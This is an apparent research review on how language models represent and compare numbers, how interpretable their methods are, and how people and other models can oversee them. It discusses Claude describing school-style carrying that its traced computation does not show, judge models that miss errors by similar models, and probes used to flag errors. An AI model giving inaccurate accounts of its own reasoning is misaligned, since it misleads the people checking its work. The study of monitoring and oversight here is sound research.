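Much of the research on models used hypotheses and experimental designs from research on people. Shah and colleagues looked for distance and size effects in models because psychologists had found them in people. Zhao and colleagues tested for splicing errors with essentially the same design that psychologists use to test for the compatibility effect.

Some of the borrowed theories are also compact. If a model's choices followed a logarithmic scale with constant noise, its Weber fraction alone would predict its accuracy on every pair. Describing a model that had memorised the answer for every pair of numbers from 1 to 1,000 could take a table of 499,500 entries.

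But a human-like method is easier to describe because it is regular, and other methods can be regular too. A model that always chose the number with the larger last digit would be just as easy to describe, though people don't compare numbers that way.

Psychologists also disagree about how people compare digits, so saying that a model "compares digits the way people do" is ambiguous. On the account of Krajcsi and colleagues, it would mean that the model relies on how strongly it associates each digit with "larger", whereas on Dehaene's it would mean that the model compares positions on a scale.

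### How a familiar pattern can mislead

A human-like pattern can lead people to assume a human-like explanation before anyone has shown that the model works that way. Cacioli's models arranged durations logarithmically but could not compare them, and a rule that uses only units produces a distance effect without any scale.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular methods for studying AI models, including probes, can similarly produce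 plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For example, numbers such as 199 and 201 have almost the same magnitude but different first digits, so they would help to distinguish the logarithmic scale in Cacioli's models from a code for first digit and length.

Even experts' labels for parts of a model can mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* re-examines an attention head that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. Researchers had also set Claude Opus 4.1 to explain parts of other models, and the paper reports that it could sometimes infer the published explanation from superficial cues instead of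 from its experiments, so an explanation that is easy to guess needs stronger evidence than its plausibility.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The best-known case where a familiar explanation doesn't match a model's method involves addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". The researchers then traced how the features influenced one another in producing the answer.

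They found two paths running side by side:

- The first path works with rough sizes. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The second path works with last digits. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

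The two paths together give the answer, though neither does alone. The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest to 92. Any rough estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer, so the first path can be wrong by almost 5 without causing a mistake.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens to get 9. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's description differs from its computation because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

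Claude's description was partly right. The model seems to have memorised that adding 6 and 9 gives a last digit of 5, as many people have. But nothing in the researchers' account corresponds to the carried 1.

This matters for predicting errors. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, and can make this mistake only when the units add up to 10 or more. If the rough-size path were too far off, the model could answer 105 as well as 85, or be wrong by ten on 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. A person who believed Claude's description would therefore pay too little attention to sums like 32 + 54.

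An intervention supports the last-digit path. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model could work out the publication year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

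The account is still incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even when it succeeds, it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. They can't strictly rule out that something like carrying also happens in a part of the network they did not capture.

### Whether models can describe their own methods

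People often misreport their own methods too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Similarly, someone comparing 47 with 62 would probably not report that the units digits had slowed them down.

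If Claude had really carried the 1, its description would have been correct, but perhaps only because the usual description of addition happened to fit what it did. A human-like method could make a model's explanations more accurate without making the model better at observing itself. The explanations would then be least reliable for unfamiliar methods, where people most need them.

Later evidence suggests that models have some ability to describe themselves. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as two flats, using random weights for attributes such as natural light and quiet. The training examples never stated the weights, but the model could report them fairly accurately. Further training on accurate reports also improved its descriptions of other decisions.

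Because the researchers drew the attribute weights at random, the model could not have repeated a common explanation from its training text. But a model that can report how much each attribute matters may be unable to report the steps of its calculation. For example, it could correctly report that it gives more weight to units than to numerals when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, and still be wrong about whether it first converts the lengths to a common unit.

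### An unfamiliar method that is easy to state

One of the most complete explanations of a neural network describes a method that nobody uses for mental arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the correct answer is 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113.

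The network places each number on several circles, much like the periodic codes in language models, and adds two numbers by combining their angles. It then scores every possible answer *c* by how closely its angle matches that of the sum:

Score of *c* = Σ *wₖ* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Here *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 113 go around a circle, and *wₖ* is the weight the network gives that circle. The correct answer matches on all five circles, while a wrong answer may match on only some. The table shows the scores for 100 + 50 if every weight is 1.

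| Answer | Distance from 37 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 1 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 8 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 16 | 2.59 |

Of these wrong answers, the network scores 53 highest and 38 lowest. On a human-like number line, 38 would score highest. The network's ranking would seem strange to someone who expected it to treat numbers as amounts, but it follows directly from the formula.

With suitable weights, the formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores for every combination of two inputs and a possible answer, about 1.4 million scores in all. This is better evidence than most explanations of language models have. However, the network is tiny and has only one task, which has an exact mathematical structure. The result shows that an unfamiliar method can be easy to explain, but gives little indication of how often this will be true in a large language model.

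Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could lead it to learn a different procedure for this kind of addition. Some networks used the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint also indicates the sum, but when the numbers are on nearly opposite sides, it is close to the centre and the signal is weak. Other networks combined several procedures or used more complicated ones.

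### Teaching a machine's concepts

Some methods may be hard to put into a formula or ordinary words. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people such methods from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. Each direction represented a concept, and they kept the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that they could teach to another network using example positions. They then gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

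Four people are too few to establish how well this works, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. Still, it is encouraging that the grandmasters apparently learned something from examples, without a name or verbal definition. They could connect the new concepts to a lifetime of chess knowledge, though, and a beginner might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

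In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people should coin new words for machine concepts and for human concepts they want machines to learn. As a demonstration, they gave a language model new words for properties such as the length of an answer. The training adjusted only the list of values representing each new word.

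In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to explain what such words meant. They tested each explanation by putting it in a prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it had the same effect. This is a sensible test because it doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds. They also found ordinary words that affected the model in a similar way, although people would see little connection in meaning. An explanation can therefore have the same effect on the model as the new word and still mislead a person who reads it.

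New terms for describing number codes could prevent some confusion. If researchers call 19 and 29 "similar" because they have the same position on the units circle, readers may assume that they are hard for the model to compare. A separate word for sharing a position on that circle would avoid this. But a new word helps only once someone has worked out what it refers to and shown that the model uses the thing it names.

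### Complete accounts and translations into text

The modular-addition network made it seem possible to eventually explain large models just as fully. Several leading teams have since given this goal less priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks completely. Complete explanations have proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text looks more tractable.

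Other researchers are more optimistic about understanding the networks themselves. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers can measure progress even without a precise definition of full understanding. For example, they can use an explanation to simulate part of a network's activity, replace the real activity with the simulated activity, and see how well the network still works. This test would apply equally to human-like and unfamiliar explanations.

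Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers were wrong to think that neurons, the individual units in a network, usually mix unrelated jobs. In improved versions of one image network, with the same size and training data, people could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer, compared with almost none in the original. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons in language models are also "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that steering models with individual neurons worked about as well as methods that need extra training.

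If this holds up, explaining unfamiliar methods would take much less work. But understanding each part of a method doesn't necessarily explain the whole. In GPT-2, "greater than" appeared only when Hanna and colleagues added up the patterns from many units.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to describe a hidden state in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, and the trained systems recover about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in hidden states. An earlier approach, *LatentQA*, trains a model to answer open-ended questions about internal activity, using examples that pair activity with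 questions and answers.

Researchers can sometimes change the model's output by editing a description and feeding it back in. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet with the word "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit rhyme in the description with a mouse rhyme, then shifted the hidden state by the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The descriptions also contain false details. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, might mention a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, but such an error would be serious in a description of a comparison, where "two lengths that are nearly equal" might be correct but the numbers wrong.

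Another problem is that this kind of training rewards a description of what the model represents, which may leave out the form of the representation and the steps that use it to compare numbers. Suppose a hidden state represents 36 by its positions on a line and several circles. The description "the number 36" could be enough for the second copy to rebuild all of those positions, because that copy started out as the same model and represents 36 in the same way. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description didn't mention a line or a circle.

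Tools that express activity as single words have a similar limitation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool in *Circuits Updates* for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, and report that it finds intermediate results of reasoning more reliably. Such a tool might show "nine" or "larger" halfway through a comparison, but no token stands for "70 degrees round the units circle".

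### Familiar, simple and shared methods

The examples so far suggest that familiar methods are often not simple, and that a method found in one model is often not common to others, although people frequently assume otherwise.

| Method | Familiar to people? | Simple to describe? | Shared across models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two positions on a line (Qwen2.5-7B) | Yes | Fairly, although it combines several local comparisons | Not established |
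| Matching a start year to later years (GPT-2 small) | Partly, if it works like remembered answers | No, it needs a sum of many patterns | Not established |
| Rough size plus last digit (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Partly, since people also estimate | Yes, in outline | Not established |
| Representing numbers on circles | Only in part, such as odd and even | Yes | Yes, in several model families |
| Adding angles (the network for remainders after division by 113) | No | Yes, one formula | Not always, even on the same task |

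Familiarity mainly helps researchers form a hypothesis and explain the result to people without technical training. Simplicity matters more for checking an explanation, because a short rule makes definite predictions about many cases. For example, the formula for remainders predicts which wrong answers will score highly, while the claim that a network has a sense of number predicts very little until someone specifies the scale and the noise.

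An explanation of how one model works is more useful if other models use the same method. Researchers could justify spending months on a complicated method if every major model used it, but they would have to start again if the next version used something else. Models can share a representation and still use different methods, as Zhong and colleagues' networks did when they placed numbers on similar circles but added them in different ways. So even if a probe finds the same line or circle in a new model, researchers still need to intervene on that model to check that it compares numbers the same way.

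## Whether human-like methods are easier to oversee

Overseeing a model here means predicting where it will fail, noticing when it has failed, and correcting it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to check doses, and the model has to compare a dose of 0.25 milligrams (250 micrograms) with a limit of 300 micrograms. A pharmacist can't recheck every comparison and must choose which ones to check. If the model has human-like weaknesses, that choice might be easier, but the pharmacist might also miss the model's errors because he or she is prone to the same ones.

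### What people expect a model to get wrong

People usually judge what a model can do from a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions followed regular patterns that a small language model could learn to predict.

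The researchers used these predictions to test how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 matched best (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) for users willing to rely on a model when they were at least 50 per cent sure of its answer. For users who needed to be 99 per cent sure, it matched worst, at 0.379. However, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on this stricter test, which used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place means little. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4 lost its large advantage when mistakes had serious consequences.

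In one example, people saw Llama-2 70B correctly answer an economics question about saving and spending, and became more confident that it could do a short sum with negative numbers. It got the sum wrong. The same inference about a person would be reasonable, since someone who understands economics can usually do arithmetic.

Other studies found similar habits. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that the things people find difficult would also be difficult for a language model.

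These habits are probably the best argument for human-like methods. If people will assume human weaknesses anyway, a model that has them will fail where people expect, and nobody needs special training to supervise it. But the likeness has to hold for the questions the model will face. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), 32 models from three families generally made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard. Even the larger models failed some very easy questions, though, so there was almost no level of difficulty at which a supervisor could safely stop checking. This pattern was clearer for tasks such as unscrambling words than for addition, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier.

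### Looking only at close numbers

A pharmacist who assumed that the model compared amounts on a human-like scale would recheck only doses that were nearly equal. This would work fairly well when the units differ, because the models in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* were least accurate on nearly equal quantities. But if those errors occur because the numeral and the unit favor different answers, the pharmacist would waste time rechecking close pairs in the same unit, such as 250 and 300 micrograms.

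Wording also affected accuracy. The models tended to do better with units written out, such as "centimeter", than with abbreviations such as "cm". They also generally did better when the question came before the two quantities than after them. Neither change affects the amounts, so a supervisor who considered only how close the amounts were would have no reason to expect a difference in accuracy.

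A supervisor who checks only close pairs of ordinary numerals could miss most of a model's errors. At the error rates Levy and Geva measured, Llama 3 8B would make 170 errors on a test of 3,000 pairs in which 1,000 differed only in the units digit, 1,000 only in the tens and 1,000 only in the hundreds. Checking only the pairs that differed in the units would catch 60 errors and miss 110, including some on pairs as far apart as 200 and 500. When models chose a test tube because its label shared digits with the target, their mistakes were just as hard to predict from the amounts.

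A supervisor can manage an unfamiliar pattern of errors if someone can teach it to them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that telling users about a model's failure patterns helped them anticipate its errors. The benefit did not show up in the combined accuracy of the person and the model, which may be why earlier attempts seemed to fail. A rule such as "check every comparison with two different units" is easy to learn and does not require the model to resemble a person.

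The model's own explanations seem less useful and can be inaccurate, as with Claude's account of addition. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. This is arguably worse for oversight than no explanation, because a more confident supervisor will probably check less.

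### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second opinion catches an error only if the second checker gets that case right. Suppose a model and a checker each get 10 per cent of comparisons wrong. The checker makes all its errors on the harder half of the pairs, where it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The share of the model's errors that the checker misses then depends on where the model makes them:

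| Where the model makes its errors | Errors the checker misses |
|---|---|
| Only on the same harder half | 20% |
| Evenly across all pairs | 10% |
| Only on the other half | 0% |

This assumes that, within a half, chance alone determines which pairs each gets wrong. If both also misread the same abbreviations, the checker would miss more errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this problem in models that check other models. They measured how similar two models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

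Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two-way comparisons, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions (81 per cent both right and 1 per cent both wrong). If they agreed on 91 per cent, their similarity would be 0.5, and each would miss 55 per cent of the other's errors instead of 10 per cent. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities for each answer and distinguishes between different wrong answers to the same question.

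Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity between models using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions (51 against 41 per cent).

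The most natural explanation for the higher scores is that judges miss more errors in answers from similar models, though they might also be better at recognising those models' correct answers. Goel and colleagues did not make any model more or less similar to its judge, so they can't show that similarity caused the higher scores.

They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading models from different companies judged correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If that figure is for pairs of judges, which fits the reported correlation of 0.56, a second judge would repeat about six in ten of the first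 one's errors.

Differences between models can also help with correction. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on examples labeled by smaller ones. The larger models generally improved more on tasks where the two models' predictions had been less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

### Whether this applies to human checkers

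No study appears to have tested whether people miss more of a model's number-comparison errors when the model's weaknesses resemble their own. They should, if they and the model fail on the same cases. People judging quantities at a glance are least reliable when the quantities are close, so a model with the same weakness would make most of its errors where those people were least likely to notice them.

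For now, people can probably check a model's work more independently than other models can. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research on other forecasts, so the comparison is rough, and neither figure measures how similar people's errors are to a model's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites more direct evidence from medicine. In a comparison on 2,133 case descriptions, doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other.

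However, people's errors are not fully independent of models' errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a close match between the everyday reasoning questions that people and 46 models got wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that people and models make similar kinds of error, but they do not necessarily make them on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues make this point about doctors and models that both fixate on a first impression.

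They propose that hospitals record the doctor's answer before revealing the model's, then count how often both are wrong. In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5 per cent of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5 per cent. Independent errors would coincide in 0.71 per cent of cases, so an observed 1.5 per cent would be a warning that doctors and the model tend to be wrong on the same cases. The same design would suit number comparison, where researchers could vary the ratio and the notation separately.

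The order matters because people may defer to the model. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors who saw a model's incorrect recommendations lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. Even a model whose weaknesses were completely different from the pharmacist's would be little help if the pharmacist accepted its answers without checking them.

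A pharmacist can also check doses by converting both amounts to micrograms on paper, and a short conventional program can do the conversion exactly, without the weaknesses of either the pharmacist or the network. Weaknesses that the two share matter more when someone first has to work out from a handwritten note which quantities to compare, because the program can only check the numbers it receives.

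### Whether likeness makes a model better

A model might also need less oversight if being human-like made it more reliable. The best evidence comes from work on images. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar pictures are. They expected networks very like or very unlike people to learn new categories from a few examples better than those in between.

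They model learning as communication between a teacher and a student. The teacher tells the student which of two familiar objects a new object is more like. If the two disagree about 10 per cent of such comparisons, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as it would with perfect agreement. This rises to 8.4 times at 30 per cent, and at 50 per cent the answers are useless. At 90 per cent disagreement, the student again needs only 1.9 times as many, because it can reverse every answer.

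The results did form a U. On photographs chosen because they fool image networks, the five most human-like networks averaged 60 per cent accuracy, the five closest to average likeness scored 10 per cent, and the five least human-like scored 31 per cent. But the theory puts the bottom of the U at 50 per cent agreement, while the experiment measured each network's distance from the average likeness, so the data support the U-shape more than this explanation of it. Likeness accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from a single example, and the relationship was much weaker for pictures of handwritten digits.

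Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, went further by making networks more human-like. They adjusted one network to match people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, then used its judgements to train others. Learning from one example per category improved in 32 of 40 tests, and accuracy on the misleading photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence that being human-like itself helps, although the other networks may also have gained from copying a capable network. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that this kind of copying seems to make networks both more human-like and better at learning from few examples.

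After the training, the networks were also more uncertain about choices that took people longer. For choices between broad categories, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. A supervisor could use this uncertainty to decide what to check, but it would not reveal errors on questions that people find easy.

Neither study involved comparing numbers, so the benefit may not extend to that task. People define what counts as a dog, but which of two doses is larger does not depend on human judgement. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that in fields such as protein folding, a model should match the laws of the subject instead of human representations, and the same seems true of arithmetic. Awad and colleagues found that models with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately, which is consistent with this.

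### Using hidden states to check answers

A supervisor might also use a probe to estimate both quantities from the model's hidden states and flag any answer that doesn't match the estimates. This seems promising because Yuchi and colleagues' probes were far more accurate than the models' own answers.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried something similar with three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. The system flagged an error when the two disagreed. This and similar detectors were more than 90 per cent accurate. Detectors trained on plain sums were also more than 80 per cent accurate on the steps of word problems.

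A simple linear probe failed, but one that read digits as positions on a circle did about as well as more flexible probes. So a network's way of representing numbers can support a useful check even if it doesn't resemble a human-like number line.

But the researchers tested the detectors on sets in which half the answers were wrong. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 comparisons, and a detector is right 90 per cent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. It would catch 9 errors and wrongly flag 99 correct answers, so more than nine in ten flags would be false. That rate might be acceptable if rechecking a dose takes seconds, but not if it delays treatment.

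For this purpose, it isn't essential that the model uses what the probe reads. The probe only has to be right when the answer is wrong. Before relying on it, a hospital would need to know several things:

- The probe works on real prescriptions. Yuchi and colleagues left out units and negative powers of ten, both of which matter for small doses, and their probes were much less precise on numbers in scientific papers.
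- It fails on different cases from the model. If the model mistakes micrograms for milligrams while reading the prescription, its hidden states may contain the wrong amount, and the probe would then confirm the wrong answer.
- It still works after the developer updates the model, since further training can change the hidden states.
- It catches errors that a conventional unit converter would miss.

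Noticing an error doesn't necessarily fix it. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the steps their detector had flagged, it corrected at most 11 per cent of its wrong steps, without spoiling any correct ones. Knowing the cause may help more. If the errors come from mixed units, the hospital can convert every dose to micrograms before the model sees it. If the model's scale is too coarse to separate close amounts, changing how the doses are written won't help, and the hospital would have to use a more exact method for those comparisons.
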